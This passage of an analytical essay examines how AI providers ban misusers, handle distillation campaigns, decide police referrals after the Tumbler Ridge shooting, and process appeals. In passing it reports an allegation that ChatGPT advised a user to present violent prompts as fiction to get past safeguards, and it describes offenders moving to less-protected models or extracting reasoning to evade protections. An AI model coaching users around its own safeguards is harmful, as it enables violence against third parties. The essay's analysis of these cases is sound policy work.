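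The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and cites the campaigns in arguing for export controls on chips. Outsiders can't check most of the attributions. The totals also can't show whether distillation grew between February and September, since Anthropic may have become better at finding it.

### Whether bans work

An organised offender can buy and set up another account after each ban, so how soon a provider bans an account matters more than how many accounts it bans in total. If the 5,000 accounts in Alibaba's first pool had carried all 151 million exchanges, each would have handled about 30,000. At a hypothetical price of $20 per fraudulent account, that would have added less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of each exchange. If Anthropic had banned accounts after an average of 300 exchanges, the added cost would have been about 7 cents per exchange, and Alibaba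 would have needed about 500,000 accounts.

Bans, like delayed scans, work better against an offender who needs continuous help. Someone who needs 40 useful answers to make a biological weapon, and loses each account after five, has to open eight accounts and explain the project again each time. This fits OpenAI's approach in biology, which combines refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction".

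The published cases include several offenders who came back. Stop News was using ChatGPT again in 2025, a year after OpenAI exposed it. The group generated fewer images than before and used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video tools. Its main African account on X had 172 followers, but the ban probably doesn't explain the low number, because the group's audience had never been very large. The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge case also had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first.

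Organised groups also plan for bans. One of the Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 had used ChatGPT to edit a report on running Facebook accounts. The report recommended keeping backup accounts and separating their activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. The operators had already used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from China, and they could have applied the same advice to their ChatGPT accounts.

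Other offenders don't need to return because they can use another model. OpenAI observed in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Nimmo and colleagues described Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware while researching how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. They also reported that an influence operation Anthropic disrupted in 2025 was linked to a group OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. The group may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's ban, or may have been using both models all along.

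Zhipu's behaviour is clearer evidence that safeguards push offenders elsewhere. Its staff tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's best model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled their results. They switched to an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model because they thought both were less well protected.

Losing access to a chatbot may not stop the activity it supported, either. After OpenAI banned a Chinese network that posted about the South China Sea, journalists at the Philippine news site Philstar found some of the network's accounts still active on X. AI companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they find. Anthropic told other AI developers about the dating apps, which used those developers' models to write short replies and edit images. It also gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded store review.

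A provider can also make the model less useful to offenders it hasn't identified. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, which makes stolen transcripts worse training material. Altering the messages that precede Claude's reasoning is a common way to extract it, and new API accounts haven't been able to do this since Fable 5.1. These measures still work when an offender changes accounts, but they also restrict honest developers who want to inspect the reasoning or edit the earlier messages.

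A provider may also have reason to delay a ban, because watching longer can help it find the rest of a network. Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and so saw how the campaign developed. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Waiting also risks letting the network collect more data, which may be acceptable in a distillation case but not when someone is planning an attack.

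None of this shows how many people a ban deters. Threat reports cover organised groups that investigators found interesting, not the much larger number of people who lose an account and perhaps never try again. Providers also can't distinguish a banned user who returns undetected from one who has given up. A provider could learn more by randomly assigning borderline accounts to a restriction or a temporary suspension, then comparing how often users in each group continued the same activity, including on other accounts the provider later linked to them.

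## When to tell the police or a parent

Banning a user from a model doesn't protect a person they intend to hurt. When a conversation suggests that a user may attack somebody, the provider also has to decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. OpenAI faced that decision about one user in June 2025 and told nobody. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

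### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's automated system flagged her account and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police, according to a letter from the company's vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

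About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Management declined, and OpenAI banned the account without making a report.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. Once her name was public, it found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and it gave the police that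 account too.

### What reviewers knew in 2025

In June 2025, reviewers could see the first account and concluded that it broke the rules. They couldn't see what happened after the ban, including some of the most disturbing alleged exchanges. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, is suing OpenAI. He alleges that Van Rootselaar later used another account and that ChatGPT advised her to present violent prompts as fiction. He also alleges that its last message to her came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing", according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. No court has tested these claims. Reviewers probably also didn't know about the mass shooting she had allegedly simulated on the gaming platform Roblox.

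But some staff wanted to call the police in June, based on the evidence they had then. Stacey alleges that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral, that the company rejected it twice, and that concern for its reputation and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI denies that motive and says its chief executive, Sam Altman, was not involved. The staff's concern counts against the decision not to refer, but how much depends on how often the same people recommended referrals for users who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI hasn't published that number.

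Van Rootselaar had also told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health, according to a ruling quoted in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If she said this on the first account, reviewers had another reason for concern.

OpenAI's own figures can support either side. The company says ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. It also says that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any of the people now suing. The lack of a named target helps explain why reviewers saw no specific plan. But more than 1,800 refusals suggest a very persistent user, and how many came before the ban matters a great deal.

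### The old criterion and the new one

In 2025, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Reviewers decided that this account didn't show credible and imminent planning.

OpenAI has since loosened the criteria because a user may be dangerous without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. Suppose a man spends a week describing how he would shoot his classmates and asks how quickly police would arrive, but never names a school or a date. Under the old criteria, a reviewer could easily have found no plan to report. Now the reviewer can refer him if the conversation as a whole suggests that he may act soon.

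O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. That is hard to reconcile with the published wording, which still requires an "imminent and credible" risk, because the attack was eight months away. Reviewers may now read "imminent" loosely, which would be defensible because they can't know when an attack will happen if no date has been set. But then users can learn little from the wording about what will lead to a referral.

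OpenAI also made the statement 16 days after the shooting, when it knew what the user had done. A fairer test would mix conversations from a few lesser-known attackers with conversations from banned users who never hurt anyone, and ask reviewers who don't recognise the cases which users they would refer. If reviewers using the criteria refer the attackers but also half of the other users, the result is much less impressive.

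The revision probably began before the shooting, since O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter. She didn't mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria, including Van Rootselaar's. A provider that loosens its criteria should probably also apply the new ones to its recent serious cases. Few cases reach that stage, so the recheck would take little work.

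### The case for telling the police more often

The rule from the section on thresholds supports referring people on fairly weak evidence. Suppose an unnecessary police visit does 10 units of harm, and referring a real attacker prevents 1,000 units on average, counting visits that fail to stop the attack. (The numbers are invented, and 1,000 may be too low for a school shooting.) The provider should refer anyone whose chance of being an attacker is above 10/1,010, or about 1%.

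A provider's report can be useful even if the provider isn't sure, because police can also find out things that the provider can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a classmate. If the chance of an attack is 1% based on the conversations alone, and police then learn something 20 times as common among attackers as among other people, the chance rises to about 17%.

A ban without a referral may be the worst combination. The user learns that someone has noticed, and the provider can no longer see what they do next unless it recognises their next account. After June 2025, OpenAI had lost sight of Van Rootselaar, and the police didn't know there was anyone to look for. Altman later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police.

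### What wider referral would cost

At a threshold of 1%, nearly all the visits would be to innocent people. If 5,000 users a quarter each had about a 1% chance of being an attacker, police would visit about 4,950 innocent people to reach 50 attackers. Some of the 4,950 would be in a mental health crisis, and armed officers at the door could make that worse. Police would also have less time for each of the 50.

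A referral can lead to arrest and detention. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. He may have been a danger to the boy, but his lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Providers should send both sides of the conversation, because investigators who see only the user's messages may not be able to tell whether the user raised an idea or was answering something the model had written.

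The cost rule counts only the people whom police visit, but wider referral also affects users who hear about it. Someone with violent thoughts they would never act on may stop mentioning them to ChatGPT, and then it can't encourage them to get help. Dangerous users may leave too. In autumn 2025, after a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer ChatGPT and would use another model. Her usage then fell by more than 90%, according to OpenAI's court filing, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI cites this against the claim that its updates had made violent material easier to get. It also shows how a provider can lose the ability to monitor the users who most need watching. Fear of a police report would give those users a stronger reason to leave.

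Fiction is especially easy to misread. A novelist may spend weeks writing about a school shooting from the killer's point of view and ask how long the police would take to arrive. But a reviewer can't clear a user just because they say it's a story. Van Rootselaar reportedly described her scenarios as fictional or hypothetical, on ChatGPT's advice, to get around its safeguards. The rest of the account may help, since a working novelist usually has other chapters and characters that don't involve killing, though a teenager writing a first story may have only the violent scene.

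The case for referral still holds when the evidence is strong, but these concerns suggest that a provider should use milder measures when the evidence is weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings.

### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company didn't disclose how many users or conversations it had drawn them from, which countries they went to, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

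The company linked to two news stories to support its claim, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about the Brazilian farmer. The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was arrested around 20 June. OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter began, which means he isn't one of the 200.

OpenAI could publish the same total whether its judgement was very good or very poor. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning serious violence, and OpenAI refers 100 of those along with 100 innocent people. Half of its 200 referrals are right. Now suppose only 100 users are planning violence, and OpenAI refers 10 of them along with 190 innocent people. The total is still 200, but only 5% of the referrals are right. The false-positive rates are about one in 5 million users in the first case and one in 2.6 million in the second, and no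 practical test could distinguish them.

Knowing the outcomes of referrals would help in judging them, but it isn't obvious what makes a referral right. If police visit a user and find no weapon, and nothing happens for a year, the visit may have prevented an attack or there may never have been one to prevent. OpenAI may not know much more than outsiders do unless the police report back. It usually learns that it missed an attacker only when the attack makes the person's name public.

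OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and include "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but the company hasn't committed to particular figures. The most useful would be how many cases reviewers escalated but didn't refer, how many referrals led police to a weapon or a plan, and how many referrals police closed without concern. These figures wouldn't give an exact precision, but they could rule out some of the worst possibilities.

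### Telling a parent

If the user is a teenager, a provider may be able to contact a parent, which is less alarming than contacting the police. Parents can link their ChatGPT account to their child's, and since autumn 2025 OpenAI may notify them if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations, and the notice includes only what they need to keep the child safe.

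Since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents when it bans a teenager for violence, if the teenager's account is linked to theirs. It is working on a similar alert for when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

Mistakenly notifying a parent usually does less harm than mistakenly sending police, so the provider can notify a parent on weaker evidence. A parent may also know that the flagged conversation was homework for a drama class. If the danger is real, a parent can lock up a gun that police don't know about.

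The notices reach only families that have linked their accounts, and a teenager who wants to avoid them can open another account. Parents may also be the wrong people to tell. Some teenagers are afraid of theirs, and in Tumbler Ridge the shooter's mother was among the victims. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* raises the question of how to make such protections feel supportive to teenagers rather than alienating. Telling teenagers in advance exactly what triggers a notice would probably help, though it would also help a few of them avoid one.

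### Is there a duty to warn?

Families of the victims had already filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California when students and staff at the school began filing another 30 in September 2026 (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia has since sued too. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence for not telling the police, and the victims and families also accuse it of aiding and abetting the shooter.

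OpenAI first argued that the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It now also argues that it had no legal duty to alert anyone. A psychotherapist may have to give a warning when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, but OpenAI says it has no such "special duty". It makes a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

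The comparison with a therapist is imperfect, and it gives both sides an argument. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge risk, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and reads very few of their conversations. But its staff did read this user's conversations, and some were worried enough to recommend calling the police. Even if a court applied the therapist's rule, the plaintiffs would still have to address the lack of an identifiable target. OpenAI's current criteria are broader than that rule because they don't require a target.

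A court that found a duty would also have to decide what triggers it. If liability begins when an employee reads a threat, a company can protect itself by having employees read less or refer everyone they are unsure about. A duty limited to cases where trained reviewers conclude that an attack is likely would create less pressure to over-report, though it might discourage reviewers from recording that conclusion. The court plans to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027.

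Canada may settle part of this by law. Bill C-34, introduced by the federal government in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence. They would also have to describe any procedures for contacting police and disclose how often they use those procedures, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. A new commission could issue guidance on when to contact police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, and fines could reach 5% of a company's global revenue.

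British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. In the Epoch Times, an opinion writer argues that it goes too far, making chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police, with unclear obligations and heavy penalties. This objection has some merit because companies will tend to report if they can be fined heavily for failing to report but not for reporting by mistake. Guidance could reduce this problem by also describing cases that companies should not refer to the police. The disclosure rule seems valuable whatever the threshold, but a count of notifications would have the same weakness as OpenAI's figure of 200 unless companies also had to disclose outcomes.

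### The duty to report child abuse material

Companies have much less discretion over child sexual abuse material. US law requires them to report apparent cases once they know of them, though it doesn't require them to search for them. OpenAI sends its reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, with information about the user, the child and the material itself where it has them. The center reviews each report and passes it to the police. OpenAI makes far more of these reports than referrals for violence.

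This duty is easier to define because the material is itself illegal, so a reviewer only has to judge what an image shows. Reviewing violent messages requires predicting what a person will do. A law that required companies to report every apparent threat would therefore produce many more mistakes, and each mistake could send police to someone's home.

Lawmakers could still borrow the idea of an intermediary. A national centre with threat-assessment staff could receive uncertain cases from several AI companies and check them against other reports before involving local police. It could also record how each case ended, which would give outsiders their first real evidence of how often the companies are right. But the centre would be another place storing private conversations from people who had done nothing wrong, so it would need strict rules on what it could keep and for how long.

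## Appeals and what they reveal about wrongful bans

A provider that bans the wrong person often finds out only if that person complains. Petra, the freelance security tester, got her account back because she appealed and could prove that a router manufacturer had hired her. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but it's hard to tell from that figure how many of its 11.4 million bans were mistakes.

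### What a sound appeal needs

How well a user can appeal a ban depends heavily on what the notice says. If OpenAI tells Petra only that she broke its usage policies, she may write back about her invoices. If the company names the rule against malicious hacking and the conversation about the router, she knows to send the contract.

Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, because people tend to defend their own decisions. In Petra's case, though, the contract probably mattered more than who reviewed the appeal.

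The provider should also set a deadline for deciding appeals. Petra has a client waiting, so a correct decision after a month might come too late to save the job. A provider could promise an answer within three working days and, if it misses that deadline, restore access to everything except the capabilities it considers dangerous.

If the appeal succeeds, Petra needs the provider to restore her login, her second account and any subscription she paid for. She also needs a clean record, since old flags could leave her with stricter refusals. A user wrongly blocked from another company's product that uses OpenAI's API may gain little by winning an appeal, because OpenAI can't yet unblock individual safety identifiers.

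The last step is to correct whatever caused the mistake. Suppose a new rule bans 1,000 accounts, 35 of the owners appeal, and 20 succeed. The provider should then fix the rule and recheck the 965 accounts whose owners didn't appeal, because the same rule banned them too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

The table compares the two companies' published procedures with the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to only some of their services.

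| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the ban | "May" give details and reasons | Lists general grounds | The facts, the rule and any use of automation |
| Who decides the appeal | A human agent | The Safeguards team | Qualified staff must supervise |
| Time limit | None stated | None stated | "Without undue delay" |
| If the appeal succeeds | Reverses the sanction | Not stated | Must reverse the sanction |
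| Correcting the rule | Periodic human checks of classifiers | Not stated | Must report the number of reversals |

None of the three guarantees a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. OpenAI also warns that it may sanction people for misusing the complaints process, for example by submitting manifestly unfounded notices. The EU act allows similar measures, but only for frequent misuse and only after a warning. Without those limits, an innocent user with weak evidence might be afraid to appeal.

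At Anthropic, a banned user must log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. The company lists three general grounds for bans: repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of its terms of service. Users contest warnings by email. Anthropic says its replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch and more email.

The volume of appeals helps explain the delays. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, they would occupy about 85 reviewers for 30 productive hours a week. A company with that many appeals will be tempted to let software decide most of them, but the software may repeat the mistake that led to a wrongful ban.

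### What EU law requires, and of which services

Under the act's text as published by the Council of the EU, a service's duties depend on what it does. Every covered service must enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. Hosting services, which store information for their users, must also give reasons when they suspend an account over something the user wrote or uploaded. Only online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, must run a complaints system, and small firms are mostly exempt.

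Chatbots don't fit these categories well. ChatGPT, for example, includes both private conversations and custom versions that are public in OpenAI's store. The act's reporting duties already applied to parts of ChatGPT before the Commission designated it a very large online search engine in August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

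ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the DSA may not help a banned user much. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because the chat function doesn't always search the web. It is still undecided whether the chat function will get its own designation. The DSA's article on complaints covers online platforms but not search engines, so the designation probably doesn't create a right to appeal by itself. However, OpenAI says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under that article.

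Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be within the act's scope. It also says its EU user numbers were well below the 45 million threshold in the six months to October 2025.

Where the complaints article applies, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must give a reasoned decision and can't leave it to software alone. A user who still disagrees can go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees but doesn't have to accept the decision.

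One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, accepts disputes over accounts suspended by Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but doesn't cover any AI chat product (*Transparency Report*, 2026). To judge a chatbot ban, an outside reviewer would also need the provider or the user to hand over the evidence, which is usually a private conversation.

A ban may also fall outside these rules because of its grounds. The duties to give reasons and hear complaints cover sanctions imposed because a user's content was illegal or broke the provider's terms. A ban for opening an account in an unsupported country isn't obviously about content.

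### Error rates in the EU reports

The act requires companies to report indicators of accuracy and the "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The section on this in OpenAI's narrative report for 2024 contains no error rate. It mainly describes a new moderation model that scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test.

The test measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's performance across all thresholds. A 42% improvement in this score could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.71 or from 0.60 to 0.85. The example also concerns the moderation of custom versions of ChatGPT, so it's of little use for judging account bans.

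OpenAI's cover letter for 2025 and Anthropic's overview for May to December 2025 don't give error rates either. Both companies put the detailed data in spreadsheets that follow an EU template. The template includes precision and recall for automated detection, according to *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, which compiles reports from 30 large services.

In these spreadsheets, OpenAI counts warnings under "suspension" of the service, so that total overstates how many people lost access. It also counts each action separately when it takes several against one piece of content. A classifier's precision doesn't measure the precision of bans, because reviewers may dismiss many of its flags.

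Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans, appeals and reversals. OpenAI's main transparency page doesn't include these, though it does give worldwide totals for child-safety reports and government requests.

### Anthropic's bans and reversals

Anthropic published its figures for the second half of 2024 in February 2025 and has since published three more sets. The last three columns below are calculated from its rounded totals.

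| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Overturn rate | Reversals per ban |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

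The overturn rate, the share of appeals that end with the sanction reversed, more than tripled between the last two periods. Reversals per ban also more than tripled. Banned users were about as likely to appeal as before, so almost all of the increase in reversals per ban came from the higher overturn rate.

Social media companies and other online platforms reverse a much larger share of contested decisions than Anthropic does. Users in the EU challenged 165 million moderation decisions over two years, and platforms overturned 30% of them, according to Commission figures that Agence Europe reported. Those figures include removals of single posts, which are very different from account bans. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that its bans are more accurate or that its appeals are harder to win.

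### Why neither rate is the share of wrongful bans

In the earlier example of three checks in a row, the provider banned 770 violators and 50 innocent users, so 6% of its bans were wrong. Suppose 20 of the innocent users and 77 of the violators appeal, and the provider reverses 15 bans, all of them wrongful. The overturn rate is 15 out of 97, or about 15%, which is more than twice the true error rate. Reversals per ban are 15 out of 820, or 1.8%, which is less than a third of the true error rate.

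The overturn rate depends on who appeals. If violators learn that appealing has no downside and sometimes works, more of them will try it, and the rate will fall even if the bans are just as accurate. Counting reversals per ban assumes that everyone who didn't appeal was guilty, but an innocent user may never see the notice or may open an account with a competitor instead.

Mistaken appeal decisions distort both figures. If a reviewer rejects Petra's appeal because the conversation still looks like an attack, her wrongful ban will appear to have been correct. A violator can also win an appeal with a convincing story, so a reversal doesn't always mean the ban was a mistake.

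Estimating wrongful bans from reversals requires knowing what share of wrongly banned users appeal and how often they succeed. If half of them appealed and 80% of those won, Anthropic's 42,000 reversals would imply about 105,000 wrongful bans in early 2026, or 0.9% of all bans. If only 10% appealed and half of those won, the total would be 840,000, or 7.4%. Both pairs of assumptions seem plausible, but the resulting estimates differ by a factor of eight.

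Even an accurate figure for the share of all bans that are wrongful could mislead ordinary users about their risk, because many banned accounts probably don't belong to ordinary users. Anthropic has described proxy networks with thousands of fraudulent accounts, and some people open several accounts. Suppose 9 million of the 11.4 million bans were of automated or duplicate accounts. If all 105,000 wrongful bans in the lower estimate were among the other 2.4 million, 4.4% of those bans would be wrongful, nearly five times the rate for all bans.

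### What could explain the jump in 2026

If the overturn rate had stayed at 3.3%, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026 instead of 42,000. The simplest explanation for the other 29,000 is that its bans became less accurate. A new rule that caught many ordinary users would have raised both the number of bans and the overturn rate.

Anthropic may also have improved its appeals while its bans stayed as accurate as before. Reviewers might have accepted more kinds of evidence or had better access to the account's history. Some appeals may also have become easier to decide. For example, an adult whom Anthropic mistook for a child could prove their age with an age check, if the company counts such cases as appeals.

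A single large fault could have produced thousands of reversals at once. The publicly reported mistakes are much too small to explain the rise. Belo, the Argentine fintech company, lost just over 60 accounts, and the American agricultural firm lost 110.

Appeals per ban barely changed as bans increased, so a wave of automated accounts doesn't fit the data very well, even though it could explain most of the increase. Bots usually have nobody to appeal for them, so such a wave should have made appeals per ban fall sharply. Resellers might have appealed in bulk to recover their accounts, but Anthropic would then have had to grant an unusual number of those appeals.

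The count may also have come to include more kinds of bans. In August 2025, Anthropic named only violations of its usage policy as grounds for action. By January 2026, it had added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The new wording can't explain the jump in the overturn rate by itself, because it already accompanied the figures for late 2025, when the rate was still 3.3%. But bans based on location may have become more common afterwards.

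The identity checks Anthropic has been rolling out might also have contributed. If many took place before July, some users may have lost their accounts after failing a check and then recovered them with a better document.

Timing may also distort the overturn rate. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 42,000 reversals all came from that period's 398,000 appeals. Some may have come from an older backlog, which would make the rate look too high. Many of the new appeals may also have been undecided in July, which would make it look too low. If Anthropic had decided only 300,000 of them, the rate among decided appeals would be 14%.

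Anthropic could distinguish between most of these explanations by publishing the number of bans, decided appeals and reversals for each month and type of violation. A single fault would cause a spike in one category, while more generous reviewers would probably raise the overturn rate in nearly every category. Figures on the age and usage of banned accounts would help identify bots.

Two further tests would show whether the bans themselves had become less accurate. Anthropic could give current reviewers a sample of the appeals it rejected in 2025. If the reviewers granted many of them, the standard for appeals has probably changed. Anthropic could also audit a random sample of bans from both periods, including those nobody appealed.

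### Documented mistakes and disputed ones

Wrongful suspensions are clearest when the company admits them. On 5 June 2026, a fault at OpenAI caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended", according to its status page. The company did not disclose the cause or how many users were affected. The incident affected logins and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and stayed open for almost 17 hours, according to Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI restored access and emailed the affected users, according to Pulsetic's copy of the status updates (2026).

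In that case, OpenAI found the fault and reversed its effects for everyone, so no user had to prove their innocence. Providers should handle any mistake that affects many accounts this way. But if a provider publishes figures only for successful appeals, as Anthropic does, those figures might not include reversals like these.

For other cases, only the user's version of events is available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collects complaints from people who lost access after uploading Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He said that Anthropic had charged him for a subscription two days before the ban. Another user said that he had appealed without success and could only export his data.

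Anthropic hadn't commented when Meduza published the article, and its published policy restricts locations rather than nationalities. The users may have broken a rule they didn't mention, for example by using Claude from Russia at some point. Anthropic may also have treated a Russian passport as evidence of living in Russia, which would be a poor test for someone who has emigrated. Some users with Chinese passports passed the same check, although China isn't a supported country either, so a ban on certain passports doesn't seem to fully explain what happened.

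Complaints from security researchers about bans for legitimate work are even harder to judge from outside. A reader would need to see the conversation, the contract and the owner's permission, and the researcher may not be free to publish any of them. The researcher may also have broken a rule without meaning harm. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so it could correctly ban someone for probing ChatGPT's safeguards in order to report a weakness. An appeal can't resolve that dispute, because it is about the rule itself. Trusted access can help some researchers get permission beforehand.

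### Whether to give reasons

One user in Georgia published the letter that Anthropic had sent him. The company wrote that its systems had "detected a large number of signals associated with your account" that violated its usage policy, and that its team had confirmed the finding. The company didn't identify the signals or the part of the policy they violated, so an innocent person would have to guess what to deny.

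The EU act sets a higher standard. When a hosting service suspends an account for breaking its terms, it must identify the rule, explain why the content breaks it and describe the facts it relied on. The explanation must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively. Anthropic's letter probably wouldn't meet this standard, but the act doesn't protect a user in Georgia.

Providers have a good reason to withhold some details. If Anthropic told the operator of a proxy network that it had linked the accounts through a shared payment card, the operator would use different cards next time. A spammer who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it. The EU act partly addresses this problem by exempting companies from giving reasons when they act against "deceptive high-volume commercial content".

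The worry is less convincing when someone is banned for what they typed. If Petra were a criminal, she would already know that she had asked for a router exploit five times and been refused, so naming the hacking rule would teach her very little. Anthropic already tells API customers which category of classifier blocked a request, so there seems to be little reason to withhold the category from a user who loses the whole account.

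In the earlier examples, a wrongful ban does 200 units of harm and a guilty user who returns undetected does 70. As a rough comparison, suppose that specific reasons help 20 more of the 50 wrongly banned users win their appeals. That prevents 4,000 units of harm, so the reasons are worth giving unless they help more than 57 of the 770 violators return undetected. That seems unlikely if the notice names only the rule and the conversation. It's much more likely if the notice explains how the provider links accounts, because one operator can use that information across thousands of accounts.

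A provider could therefore tell every banned user which rule it applied and, in most cases, the date of the conversation, while keeping its thresholds and linking methods secret. This would have been enough for Petra. It would be less useful to someone whose account the provider had wrongly linked to a criminal's, because that person needs to challenge the secret evidence. An independent reviewer could examine that evidence without showing it to the user. The EU's outside bodies might be able to do this if they covered AI services and the providers agreed to cooperate.
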